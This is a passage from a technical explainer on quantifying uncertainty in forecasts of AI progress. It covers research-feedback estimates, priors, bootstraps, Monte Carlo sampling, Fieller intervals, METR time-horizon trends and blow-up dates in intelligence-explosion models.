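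Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues, who use these estimates for their takeoff calculation, list the 90% credible intervals without naming the fields. The first runs from 0.727 to 2.094, the second from 0.380 to 2.708, and the third from 1.069 to 3.212. The first is almost certainly for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill present the fields in the order given above, and the first two intervals resemble the 2024 intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Only the third lies wholly above 1, as Ho and Whitfill report for language models.

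#### What counts as research effort

These intervals depend on using papers as the measure of effort. A count of language papers leaves out ideas that came from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to computer vision. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the effort counted, the true $r$ is higher than the estimate. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors, which could grow at a different rate.)

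Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power. In continuously compounded rates per year, staff grew at about 0.85, compute at 1.3 and software efficiency at 1.1. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, roughly its share of research spending, so

$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This is below all three of the central estimates from papers.

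The result changes more if AI multiplies the researchers but not the computing power for their experiments. If extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute, as a common economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) assumes, the number that must exceed 1 is no longer $r$ but $(1-0.67)\,r$, about a third of $r$. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates then fall below 1, and the interval for language models goes from 1.07–3.21 to 0.36–1.07. A reader could not anticipate this shift from the original interval, which was calculated using a fixed definition of "research effort".

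Chan and colleagues discuss other possible errors. The estimates may be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the years in the data and some algorithms help only at large scale, so some gains attributed to software may have needed more compute. But most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

### How much the prior matters

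The computer vision interval can show how far a prior moves the answer when data are scarce. The calculation is easiest with the natural logarithm of $r$. On that scale, the interval corresponds roughly to a normal distribution with its centre at $x = 0.21$ (an $r$ of 1.23) and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.32. Suppose for the sake of argument that this came from data alone. If the prior for $\log r$ is also normal, with centre $m_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, the centre of the posterior is a weighted average:

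$$m = \frac{x/s^2 + m_0/s_0^2}{1/s^2 + 1/s_0^2}$$

The posterior's variance is 1 divided by the denominator. Suppose one person's prior is centred on an $r$ of 0.5 and another's is centred on 2. If both have an $s_0$ of 0.5, each thinks $r$ is probably within a factor of 2.3 of their central guess. The last column of the table shows what would happen with sixteen times as many independent observations and the same central estimate.

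| Prior | Posterior median of $r$ | Chance that $r > 1$ | Same, with 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in $\log r$ | 1.23 | 74% | 99.6% |
| Centred on 0.5 | 0.95 | 42% | 99.1% |
| Centred on 2 | 1.42 | 90% | 99.7% |

Two people with defensible priors can use the present data and disagree about whether acceleration is more likely than not. They would barely differ if they had sixteen times as much data. The table probably understates this problem because the published interval already incorporates Ho and Whitfill's own prior, so the data behind it must be weaker than the calculation assumes.

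More data would not necessarily help either. A measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than assuming that effort has no effect ($\lambda = 0$). Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure does, so analysts also have to choose the measure largely from prior beliefs.

### Why the ratio is easier to estimate than its parts

Under steady growth, the feedback law requires $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$, so measuring the two growth rates gives $\lambda/\beta$ but not $\lambda$ or $\beta$ alone. Exponents of 1.4 and 1.0 fit exactly as well as 0.7 and 0.5. Plotted against $\lambda$ and $\beta$, the posterior would form a long, thin ridge along a line through the origin.

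To separate the exponents, an analyst needs a period in which the growth of effort changed. Writing $g$ for the growth rate of quality, the feedback law implies

$$\frac{d \log g}{dt} = \lambda g_E - \beta g$$

If effort suddenly starts growing faster, $g$ rises until $\beta g$ equals $\lambda g_E$. This happens sooner when $\beta$ is larger, so we can infer $\beta$ from the speed of the adjustment. A single average growth rate for the whole period doesn't show that speed.

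Ho and Whitfill therefore warn that they cannot estimate the exponents well, but hope that the ratio is still reasonable. They regard a $\lambda$ above 1 as unrealistic, because doubling the researchers would then more than double the rate of progress, yet their central estimates of $\lambda$ average 1.40. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, encounters a related problem in a model with more exponents. The level of technology has no natural unit, so data can determine several of the exponents only up to a common scale, but can still determine the ratios that control whether progress accelerates.

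The ratio is enough to tell whether $r$ exceeds 1. But the 17-month takeoff that Chan and colleagues calculated also depends on $\lambda - \beta$, so it relies on numbers that the data hardly constrain. A better estimate of $r$ would not fix this.

#### Drawing the exponents separately

When a paper reports separate intervals for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, drawing each independently from its own interval loses the ridge in their joint distribution. Suppose that $\log\lambda$ and $\log\beta$ each have a standard deviation of 0.5, around central values of 1.40 and 1.01, and that $\log r$ has a standard deviation of 0.3. These three standard deviations are consistent only if $\log\lambda$ and $\log\beta$ have a correlation of 0.82.

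If the modeller draws $\lambda$ and $\beta$ jointly, the 90% range for $r$ is 0.85 to 2.27, and $r$ exceeds 1 in 86% of draws. If she draws them separately, the range becomes 0.43 to 4.43 and the share falls to 68%. Some separate draws will pair a $\lambda$ of 2.31 with a $\beta$ of 0.61. Each value is only one standard deviation from its central value, but the pair gives an $r$ of 3.8, which the data all but rule out. With such a pair, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 3.2, compared with 1.3 at the central values, so these pairs produce the fastest takeoffs in the simulation.

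Using whole draws from the posterior solves this problem. If the original study published only intervals, drawing $r$ and $\beta$ and then calculating $\lambda = r\beta$ approximates those draws much better than drawing $\lambda$ and $\beta$ directly.

### A bootstrap and a posterior on the same data

With plenty of well-behaved data, a bootstrap and a posterior with a weak prior usually give similar intervals. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) provides an example of how they can differ. The paper studies how to predict when language models will start to score better than chance on a task, using only models too weak to do so.

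They found that a model finetuned on a task, meaning given extra training on examples of it, starts to succeed at a lower strength, and that more examples lower the point further. They measured strength by the model's prediction error, or loss, and fitted a curve for the loss at which success begins:

$$\text{threshold}(n) = k\,(\log n)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants to estimate. Extending the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives the prediction for a model without finetuning. The uncertainty estimate uses a uniform prior on the parameters and 100,000 MCMC samples.

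One of their tests used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, and Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed on the problems at around 325 billion parameters. The MCMC interval was 244 to 509 billion, and a bootstrap gave 225 to 830 billion. The lower limits nearly agree, but the bootstrap's upper limit is much higher.

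A likely reason is that the fit used only three model sizes. As in METR's bootstrap, a resample that omits the most informative results leaves little data to constrain the curve. MCMC uses all the data in every draw and relies on the assumed noise to determine how far the curve can vary. Neither interval is obviously right, and nobody could check the prediction because Meta had not trained a larger LLaMA 2. Across their experiments, Snell and colleagues generally found that the two methods gave similar intervals.

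Their other tests had known answers, and some of the results were less reassuring. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the prediction from the full data missed the true threshold by 0.003 nats, the unit of loss. When they left out the three smallest finetuning sets, it missed by 0.99 nats, ten times the error they counted as acceptable. The 90% interval for the size of the miss was 0.91 to 1.10, so the posterior was narrow and nearly all of it was far from the true threshold. MCMC had sampled the posterior properly, but the curve did not extrapolate well from the remaining data.

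### Judged distributions

Some parameters have no data to fit. For example, nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so nobody has measured how far software can improve during it before reaching physical limits. A modeller can still ask a knowledgeable person for an estimate, or supply one herself.

Modellers commonly ask an expert for a low value that the truth has a 10% chance of falling below, then a high value that it has a 10% chance of exceeding, and only then a middle value. Asking for the extremes first makes the expert less likely to settle on a best guess and add a little on either side. The modeller then fits a curve to the answers, shows the expert what it implies, and lets them revise.

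Experts often start from data and then adjust their estimates by argument. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, adjusted his median for $r$ in several steps, one of which put it at about 3. He then lowered it because researchers had used ever larger computers, and each new scale may have offered easy discoveries that would not exist with a fixed stock of hardware. As evidence, he noted that the efficiency of image recognition doubles every 16 months in an OpenAI estimate that allows for this effect, compared with every 9 months in an Epoch estimate. Applying the slower rate mechanically would cut $r$ by 44%. How much of that cut to accept is a matter of judgement, and careful people could disagree.

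#### The shape of the distribution

A low and a high value do not determine a distribution, so the modeller also has to choose a shape. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses log-uniform distributions for its parameters. Between limits $a$ and $b$, a log-uniform distribution has the density

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{x\,\log(b/a)}$$

A log-uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$ gives every doubling within the range the same probability, so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. The median is $\sqrt{ab}$. Values outside the range are impossible, and values just inside the limits are as plausible, on a log scale, as those in the middle. Few people believe either of these things about a real quantity, but the distribution is a simple way to express ignorance of its order of magnitude.

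A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The distribution makes middle values more likely than extreme ones and has no upper limit. It suits a quantity that is the product of many factors. Someone who gives $a$ and $b$ as a 90% range thinks there is a 10% chance that the true value is outside it.

Suppose a person says that $r$ is between 0.5 and 3. A uniform distribution over that range gives an 80% chance that $r$ is above 1. A log-uniform gives 61%, and a log-normal with 0.5 to 3 as its 90% range gives 65%. The uniform gives a higher chance because it puts more probability on large values. Its median is 1.75, compared with 1.22 for the other two. The person may never have thought about this difference, so the modeller's choice of distribution partly determines the probability attributed to them.

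#### Combining sources that disagree

Forecasters often have several distributions for the same parameter. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of how fast AI efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. The usual way to combine such sources is a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their probability densities:

$$p(x) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(x), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Each sample from the pool is a value drawn from a single source, which is chosen at random with probability equal to its weight.

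For example, one person might accept Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimate based on papers, 1.07 to 3.21, while another might insist on the compute correction, which gives 0.36 to 1.07. Treating the intervals as log-normal distributions gives a 97% chance of a value above 1 for the first and 7% for the second. Pooling the two distributions with equal weights gives a 52% chance, with a 90% range of 0.40 to 2.84.

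Averaging the values themselves would be a mistake. Drawing one number from each source and taking their geometric mean each time would shrink the 90% range to 0.73–1.58, with its centre at 1.07. Both people consider that value unlikely, since it lies at the bottom edge of one interval and the top edge of the other. The linear pool shows their disagreement as two separate peaks.

The result now depends heavily on the weights. The chance of a value above 1 is 79% if the paper-based estimate has a weight of 80%, and 25% if it has a weight of 20%. Pooling also does not account for whether sources are independent. Three estimates based on the same dataset are counted separately, although they share the same errors.

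#### For and against

The best argument for expert-judged distributions is that fixing a parameter at a single value is also a judgement, and a much more confident one. With a distribution, the modeller can see how strongly the forecast responds to the parameter and whether it is worth measuring. Readers who disagree can substitute their own range and rerun the model.

The argument against expert-judged distributions is that their width measures one person's doubt. It shrinks if the expert becomes more confident, whether or not they have learned anything, and a cautious expert and a bold one can give very different widths for the same parameter. The width of a bootstrap interval, by contrast, comes from variation in the data and shrinks predictably as the data grow. Because an expert's "90%" doesn't come from a sampling procedure, the only test is whether the truth falls inside that expert's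 90% ranges about nine times in ten.

People can check short-range forecasts against what happens. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the year's longest time horizon, and within two months METR's measurement of a new model led her to think her forecast was too low. Forecasts about a fully automated research programme can't be checked this way until it is too late for them to be useful. People who have been well calibrated on yearly questions may deserve some trust on these too, but whether their calibration carries over is itself a judgement.

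## From parameter draws to a distribution of dates

With a source of parameter draws, a modeller can run the growth model on each draw and collect the dates. The arithmetic for a trend model is simple enough to check by hand, and it already shows much of what can go wrong.

### The crossing date

Suppose the best AI's time horizon in February 2026 is estimated at 12 hours, with a 95% probability that the true figure is within a factor of 2 of this. The target is 167 hours, or one working month. This example illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The starting horizon matches METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, but METR's interval was much wider.

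Count time from February 2026, and let $H$ now stand for the base-2 logarithm of the target. The earlier formula for the crossing date becomes

$$t^* = \frac{H-a}{b}$$

The intercept $a$ is $\log_2 12$, or 3.58, and $H$ is $\log_2 167$, or 7.38, so the numerator is 3.8 doublings. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for AIs released since 2023. At that rate, 3.8 doublings take 498 days, which would end around the middle of 2027. At the limits of METR's interval, 107 and 161 days, they take 407 and 612 days.

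This range assumes the starting horizon is exact. If the true horizon was 24 hours, the AI needs one fewer doubling and the date moves 131 days earlier. If it was 6 hours, the date moves 131 days later. So uncertainty in the starting horizon alone gives a range of 367 to 629 days, slightly wider than the range from the doubling time.

Combining the two early limits gives 300 days, and combining the two late limits gives 773. Each result requires two unlikely errors in the same direction, so a 95% band should be narrower than this range.

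### The Monte Carlo procedure

A Monte Carlo calculation combines the errors by sampling them. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, describes the procedure for laboratory measurements, and it carries over to forecasts almost unchanged:

1. Choose the number of draws, $M$.
2. Draw $M$ sets of parameter values from their joint distribution.
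3. Run the model on each set to get $M$ dates.
4. Sort the dates from earliest to latest.
5. Calculate a central value, such as the mean or median, and the standard deviation.
6. Read off the band. For a 95% band, take the dates 2.5% and 97.5% of the way down the sorted list.

In the example, each set contains a starting horizon and a doubling time. A factor of 2 is one doubling, so the base-2 logarithm of the starting horizon can have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/1.96 = 0.51$ doublings. Both limits of the doubling time differ from 131 by a factor of about 1.23, which suggests a log-normal distribution. The natural logarithm of the doubling time then has a standard deviation of 0.104.

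One draw might pair a horizon of 15 hours with a doubling time of 120 days, which gives 417 days. Another might pair 9 hours with 140 days, which gives 590. Over many independent draws, the median settles at 496 days and the mean at 500, with a 95% band from 345 to 680 days. The band is longer on the late side than on the early side because the calculation divides by $b$.

On a lopsided distribution, more than one range holds 95% of the dates. The shortest such range in the example is about 337 to 671 days. Forecasters usually quote the range that leaves out 2.5% of the dates at each end, which is easier to explain.

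Each draw in this calculation is a different guess about a single fixed trend, so the random numbers do not represent chance events in the world. OIML makes the same point about measurements, saying that the problem is deterministic and sampling is just a convenient way to work out the distribution. Each resulting date is when the trend line reaches 167 hours. The first AI to reach 167 hours could come earlier or later because real AIs scatter around the line, and accounting for that scatter requires a prediction interval.

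### How many draws are enough

A second run with new random numbers gives a slightly different band. This difference is Monte Carlo error. The error in the mean is the standard deviation of the dates divided by $\sqrt{M}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many draws. The limits of the band are less stable, because few draws land near them. For the example:

| Draws | Typical error in the mean | Typical error in the late limit | Standard deviation of the dates |
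|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 days | 8 days | 85 days |
| 10,000 | 0.9 days | 2.6 days | 85 days |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 days | 0.3 days | 85 days |

The last column does not shrink with more draws because it measures parameter uncertainty, which only better information about the starting horizon or the doubling time would reduce. If someone ran a million draws and reported "500 days, give or take 0.2", the 0.2 would measure only the precision of the calculation.

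OIML suggests using at least $10^4/(1-p)$ draws for a band that holds a share $p$ of the outcomes, which means 200,000 for a 95% band. It also offers a stopping rule, in which the modeller runs batches of 10,000 draws until twice the standard error of every result, estimated by comparing batches, is smaller than a chosen tolerance. In the example, a tolerance of 5 days needs only about two batches, while half a day needs over a million draws, which still takes only seconds for a trend model. If each run of the model is slow, OIML suggests 50 or 100 runs and fitting a normal distribution to the results, which at least takes account of the model's curvature.

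Monte Carlo error is rarely a problem in published trend forecasts. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 perturbations of their data to get an 80% band about two years wide. If the resulting dates were roughly normally distributed, the Monte Carlo error in each end of the band was about 5 days.

### The delta method

The delta method gets an approximate band without any sampling. It replaces the model with a straight line that has the same slope at the best estimate, then adds up the errors. For the crossing date, the two slopes are

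$$\frac{\partial t^*}{\partial a} = -\frac{1}{b}, \qquad \frac{\partial t^*}{\partial b} = -\frac{t^*}{b}$$

and the variance of the date is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(t^*) \approx \frac{1}{b^2}\left(\sigma_a^2 + 2\,t^*\sigma_{ab} + t^{*2}\sigma_b^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard errors of the intercept and slope and $\sigma_{ab}$ is their covariance. The expression in brackets is the variance of the trend line's height at the time $t^*$. Dividing by $b^2$ converts an error in height, measured in doublings, into an error in time.

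In the example, $\sigma_a$ is 0.51, $\sigma_b$ is 0.0008 doublings per day and the covariance is zero. The starting horizon contributes $131 \times 0.51 = 67$ days of standard deviation, and the slope contributes $131 \times 498 \times 0.0008 = 52$ days. Because the covariance is zero, the variances add, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{67^2 + 52^2} = 85$ days and the 95% band is $498 \pm 166$, or 332 to 664 days.

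The starting horizon accounts for about 60% of the variance in this calculation, so a better measurement of today's AIs would reduce the uncertainty more than a better estimate of the doubling time. The starting horizon and the doubling time contribute equally for a target of about 360 hours, or two working months, and the doubling time contributes more for longer targets.

Compared with Monte Carlo, the delta method puts the early limit 13 days too early and the late limit 16 days too early. Its band is always symmetric, so it cannot reproduce the longer late side. OIML recommends checking the approximation against Monte Carlo. If the 85 days is quoted to one significant figure, the two methods may differ by at most 5 days at either limit. The delta method fails that test even in this mild case, although few people would change a plan over two weeks.

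The approximation can fail much more badly than this. It requires a model that is smooth and nearly linear across the whole plausible range of the parameters, and an output distribution that is close to normal. A jump or sharp bend in that range breaks the first condition. So does a slope $b$ that might be close to zero, because small changes in $b$ then change $1/b$ enormously.

### Why the dates are skewed

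Slow growth delays the date by more than fast growth brings it forward. Suppose the slope is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 doublings per year. Completing 3.8 doublings takes 1.27 years at the average slope of 3, 0.84 years at 4.5, and 2.53 years at 1.5. The mean of the last two times is 1.69 years, five months longer than at the average slope.

The same thing happens with any spread of slopes, because $1/b$ is a convex function. If the errors in $a$ and $b$ are independent and the slope is fairly well known, then

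$$\operatorname{E}[t^*] \approx \frac{H-a}{b}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{b^2}\right)$$

with $a$ and $b$ on the right standing for their average values. In the example the correction is about 1%, or 5 days. If the slope's standard error were 30% of the slope, it would be 9%, or about 45 days. A forecaster who plugs in the average slope and calls the result the expected date is therefore a little too early.

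The approximation fails if the slope has a normal distribution. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, points out that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance. A normal distribution always gives some probability to slopes near zero, and a slope of 0.01 doublings per year puts the crossing date 380 years away. Such draws are rare but so extreme that the average never settles, however many draws the modeller makes. If the slope is known precisely, they may be too rare to appear in any practical simulation.

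The median and the other quantiles exist even if the mean does not, so they are the safer summary. They are correct only if the modeller handles falling trends properly. A slope of −0.5 doublings per year gives $t^* = -7.6$ years, so sorting by $t^*$ would put that draw among the earliest dates. It should be treated as "never" and placed after all the finite dates. If more than 2.5% of the draws never reach the target, the 95% band has no finite upper limit.

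### Fieller's theorem

The statistician Edgar Fieller found a way to calculate an interval for a ratio without dividing by the uncertain quantity. Take any candidate time $t$. If the trend reaches the target at that time, $H - a - bt$ is zero. Its estimated value will differ from zero by a normally distributed error, because it is just a sum of terms with normal errors. The 95% interval contains every $t$ for which the difference is small enough to be due to chance:

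$$(H - a - b\,t)^2 \;\le\; 1.96^2\left(\sigma_a^2 + 2\,t\,\sigma_{ab} + t^2\sigma_b^2\right)$$

On a chart with a confidence band around the trend line and a horizontal line at the target, the Fieller interval is the part of the horizontal line inside the band. It runs from the date when the band's upper edge reaches the target to the date when the lower edge does.

Multiplying out the inequality gives a quadratic in $t$, and the coefficient of $t^2$ is $b^2 - 1.96^2\sigma_b^2$. If this is positive, the data rule out a slope of zero and the interval is finite. In the example, the interval runs from 348 to 691 days, close to the Monte Carlo band. Its upper limit is slightly later than the band's because Fieller's method assumes a normal distribution for the slope, which makes slow growth slightly more likely.

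If the coefficient is negative, the lower edge of the confidence band never reaches the target. Suppose the slope came from a few AIs and its standard error was 60% of its value. Fieller's interval would then include every date from 214 days after the start onwards. It would also include dates more than 7.7 years before the start, which correspond to falling trends that were once above 167 hours. The delta method would still give a finite band, from 102 days before the start to 1,097 days after it. When the starting horizon is also very uncertain relative to the distance to the target, the Fieller interval may include every date.

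Franz regards an infinite interval as an unavoidable consequence of estimating a ratio. If the data are compatible with no growth, they are also compatible with the AI never reaching the target. According to a result that he calls the Gleser–Hwang theorem, any method that always gives finite limits, such as the delta method or the ordinary bootstrap, can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. In one set of published measurements that Franz re-analysed, the denominator was only just distinguishable from zero, and Fieller's upper limit was 498 while every other method's was below 10.

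Publishing only the finite intervals does not help. Franz notes that their true coverage can be arbitrarily low too, because this selection removes the cases in which the data were least informative.

Franz's simulations suggest that the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap work well if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. For a doubling time of 131 days, a standard error of a third would give a 95% interval of about 79 to 378 days. METR's interval for the trend since 2023 is far narrower, with a standard error of about 10%, so all the methods roughly agree. Trends fitted to a few recent AIs are more of a concern.

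A Monte Carlo calculation can hide the problem, depending on the distribution the modeller chooses. The log-normal distribution in the example cannot produce an infinite doubling time, so every draw gets a date. This does little harm when the data already rule out a flat trend. When they do not, the band is finite because the modeller assumed that growth continues. That assumption may well be reasonable, but the modeller needs to justify it separately.

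### Drawing the intercept and slope together

The example draws the starting horizon and the doubling time independently. A modeller who takes both $a$ and $b$ from one fitted line cannot do this, because their errors are linked, like those of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ in the feedback law. A least-squares line always passes through the average point of its data. If the line is too steep, it pivots around that point, so it is too low at earlier dates and too high at later ones. When the AIs' individual errors are independent and equally large,

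$$\sigma_{ab} = -\bar t\,\sigma_b^2$$

where $\bar t$ is the average release date, counted from wherever the modeller has put $t = 0$.

Suppose she counts years from the start of 2020 and the average release date is October 2024, so $\bar t$ is 4.75. The slope is 2.79 doublings per year with a standard error of 0.29, and the line's height in October 2024 has a standard error of 0.5 doublings. The intercept is then the horizon that the line implies for January 2020, almost five years before the average release date. Its standard error is about 1.5 doublings, and its correlation with the slope is −0.94.

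Drawing the intercept and slope jointly gives the crossing date a standard deviation of about 123 days, while drawing them separately gives about 345 days. Some of the separate draws will combine an intercept and a slope that are each one standard error too high. The resulting line passes through October 2024 at seven times the average horizon in the data. A bootstrap round would be unlikely to produce such a line.

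Keeping each draw whole solves the problem here too. OIML mentions another fix, rewriting the model in terms of quantities with independent errors. For a straight line, this means counting time from the average release date. Then $\bar t$ is zero, so the covariance disappears and the modeller can safely draw the two parameters separately.

Putting $t = 0$ at the end of the data, as the 12-hour example does by starting in February 2026, reverses the sign of the correlation between the starting horizon and the slope. If METR has overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks, for instance, the recent horizons are too high and the trend is too steep. Both errors make the crossing date earlier, so they add up instead of cancelling. With a correlation of 0.5, the delta method's band widens from 166 to 202 days either side. Independent draws would therefore make the band too narrow here, although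 they made it far too wide in the 2020 version.

### The choice of data window

All of these calculations start from one doubling time and its interval. METR's table offers three, depending on the first year of data, and with a 12-hour start they give very different dates:

| AIs released since | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 498 days |
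| 2024 | 89 days | 338 days |

The Monte Carlo band for the 2023 trend was 345 to 680 days. The central estimates from the other two windows fall outside it, one below and one above. Starting the data in 2024 instead of 2023 shifts the date by 160 days, about the distance from the middle of the band to its edge. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the difference is noise.

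The forecast by Kwa and colleagues has the same sensitivity. Their central estimate for one-month AI was mid-2029, and their band was fairly narrow because they gave little probability to growth much slower than one doubling every eight months. Using only the 2024–2025 trend would move the central estimate earlier by roughly the width of that band and put about half the probability in late 2026 and 2027.

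A modeller who cannot choose between windows can first draw a window and then draw a doubling time from that window's estimate. This gives a linear pool of the three trends. Suppose she weights the windows equally, assumes that the 89-day estimate is as uncertain in relative terms as the 131-day one, and takes the interval for the 2019 trend from METR's older suite. The 95% band then runs from roughly 260 to 920 days, about twice as wide as before. Almost all of the extra width comes from differences between the windows' estimates. The equal weights are her judgement.

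## Feedback models, where a small change in a parameter changes the kind of outcome

Slopes near zero cause few problems when a forecaster extends METR's time-horizon trend, because the data rule out a flat trend. The feedback law is also sensitive near $r = 1$, but most published intervals for $r$ include 1. A forecaster who draws $r$ from one of those intervals gets some runs in which progress becomes infinite within a year or two and others in which it never does.

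### The blow-up date

When AI systems do all the research, effort is proportional to software quality. With the constants folded into a single $c$, the feedback law becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda - \beta = \beta(r-1)$$

Write $A_0$ for today's software quality and $g$ for today's proportional growth rate, so that $g = cA_0^{\varepsilon}$.

The climb from $A$ to $A + dA$ takes a time of $dA/(cA^{1+\varepsilon})$. To test whether a growth equation reaches infinity, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds up these small times over the whole climb and checks whether the total is finite. For the feedback law with $\varepsilon$ above zero, it is:

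$$T^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{c\,A^{1+\varepsilon}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon\,c\,A_0^{\varepsilon}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon g}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero or negative, the total grows without limit and there is no blow-up date, although $A$ keeps rising. Stopping the sum early gives the time until quality reaches $M$ times today's level:

$$t(M) = \frac{1 - M^{-\varepsilon}}{\varepsilon g}$$

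This formula also works for negative $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it becomes $(\log M)/g$, the usual result for exponential growth.

The growth rate at time $t$ is $g/(1 - t/T^*)$, so it reaches ten times today's rate when $t$ is nine-tenths of $T^*$. The table uses $\beta = 1.01$ and $g = 0.154$ a month, which gives an initial doubling time of 4.5 months.

| $r$ | 1,000 times today's quality | Ten times today's growth rate | Infinity |
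|---|---|---|---|
| 2.094 | 5.9 months | 5.3 months | 5.9 months |
| 1.386 | 15.5 months | 15.0 months | 16.7 months |
| 1.1 | 32 months | 58 months | 64 months |
| 1.01 | 43 months | 48 years | 54 years |
| 0.99 | 46 months | never | never |
| 0.727 | 135 months | never | never |

(The 17 months that Chan and colleagues give for a tenfold speed-up is longer than the 15 here because they let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months.)

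The blow-up date is inversely proportional to $r - 1$, so the same error in $r$ shifts the date much more when $r$ is close to 1. Lowering $r$ by 0.1 delays the date by about six months if $r$ starts at 1.386, but if $r$ starts at 1.1, there is no longer a blow-up date.

The answer jumps to "never" as $r$ falls below 1 only if the forecaster asks when the model reaches infinity or a large speed-up. Forecasts of takeoff length are usually about a speed-up. The time to a thousandfold improvement, by contrast, changes by only three months between an $r$ of 1.01 and one of 0.99, because both runs stay close to exponential for years.

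### Where the model stops applying

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects the infinity to happen. He suggests treating it as physicists often treat infinities in their equations, as a sign that some effect missing from the model must take over before that date. Chan and colleagues name a few candidates: researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, hardware can only run so fast, and $r$ must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits.

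The 1960 forecast of an infinite population in November 2026 soon proved wrong. According to Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

If each round of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, growth can't become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, as Ord stresses. In a version of the feedback law where improvements take three months to reach the AI workforce, Li and colleagues find that an $r$ of 1.386 makes the logarithm of $A$ double about every 6.4 months, with no blow-up. Simulations with bottlenecks and ceilings behave differently from both the delayed and undelayed versions.

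How much this matters for the date depends on $r$. At $r = 1.386$, quality reaches a thousand times today's level only five weeks before the blow-up, so a model that fails beyond that level still gives nearly the right date. At $r = 1.01$, the blow-up is 54 years away, and halfway through that time quality would already be about $10^{30}$ times today's. Nobody has a reason to trust the feedback law over such a range. The very late blow-up dates in a simulation are therefore the least believable, and a modeller could reasonably count many of them as "never".

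Here, a run "explodes" if the modeled quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. In reality, this would mean progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

### Two medians from the same draws

Li and colleagues calculate how uncertainty in $r$ affects the blow-up date. They fit a log-normal distribution to the interval of 0.727 to 2.094 that Chan and colleagues report for one subfield of AI research, and keep $\beta$ at 1.01 and $g$ at 0.154. In 74.3% of draws, $r$ is above 1 and growth explodes. Among those draws, the median time to blow-up is 17.3 months, 15% take more than five years, and 7% take more than ten.

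The median over all the draws is later, and it needs no simulation. A higher $r$ always gives an earlier date, so sorting the draws by $r$ also sorts them by date, with "never" last. The middle draw therefore has the median $r$, which for a log-normal distribution is the geometric mean of the two limits:

$$r_{\text{med}} = \sqrt{0.727 \times 2.094} = 1.234, \qquad T^*_{\text{med}} = \frac{1}{1.01 \times 0.234 \times 0.154} \approx 27.5 \text{ months}$$

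The ten-month gap comes from the draws that never explode. Leaving them out removes the slowest 26% of the distribution, so the median of the remaining draws is much earlier. Both medians are correct, but a reader who sees "median 17 months" without the condition will probably think there is an even chance of an explosion by then, when only 37% of all draws have exploded by 17.3 months.

The 17.3 months is close to the 16.7 months in the table by coincidence, so it doesn't confirm that figure. The 16.7 comes from a single run at an $r$ of 1.386, while the 17.3 comes from a distribution of $r$ centred on 1.234, with every draw below 1 then removed.

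A band for the date has no upper limit here. The middle 90% of draws runs from 5.9 months to never. Even the middle half runs from 12 months to never, because slightly more than a quarter of the draws have an $r$ below 1.

Li and colleagues warn that these figures check the calculation under the chosen prior but don't support the prior or the interval behind it. Repeating the calculation with other intervals shows how much the result depends on the interval. The table keeps $\beta$ and $g$ as before and fits a log-normal distribution to each of the three intervals that Chan and colleagues list. The last row uses the language-model interval after Ho and Whitfill's correction for scarce compute.

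| 90% interval for $r$ | Draws that explode | Median among those | Median over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 to 2.094 | 74% | 17.3 months | 27.5 months |
| 0.380 to 2.708 | 51% | 12.8 months | 37 years |
| 1.069 to 3.212 | 97% | 7.3 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.36 to 1.07 | 7% | 54 months | never |

The second row has a shorter conditional median than the first but a much lower probability of an explosion, so a report that gave only the conditional median would make the second distribution look like the faster forecast. The wider distribution puts more draws of $r$ well above 1, where blow-up is quick, and more below 1, which the conditional median excludes. Its median time over all draws is 37 years only because the median $r$ is 1.014. If the median $r$ were slightly below 1, the median time would be "never". Because the median time is so sensitive to $r$, the share of draws that explode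 by a fixed date is more informative.

The dates also depend on $\beta$ and $g$, but the exploding share does not. Halving $\beta$ would double every date in the first row and leave the share at 74%.

### Why the mean is infinite

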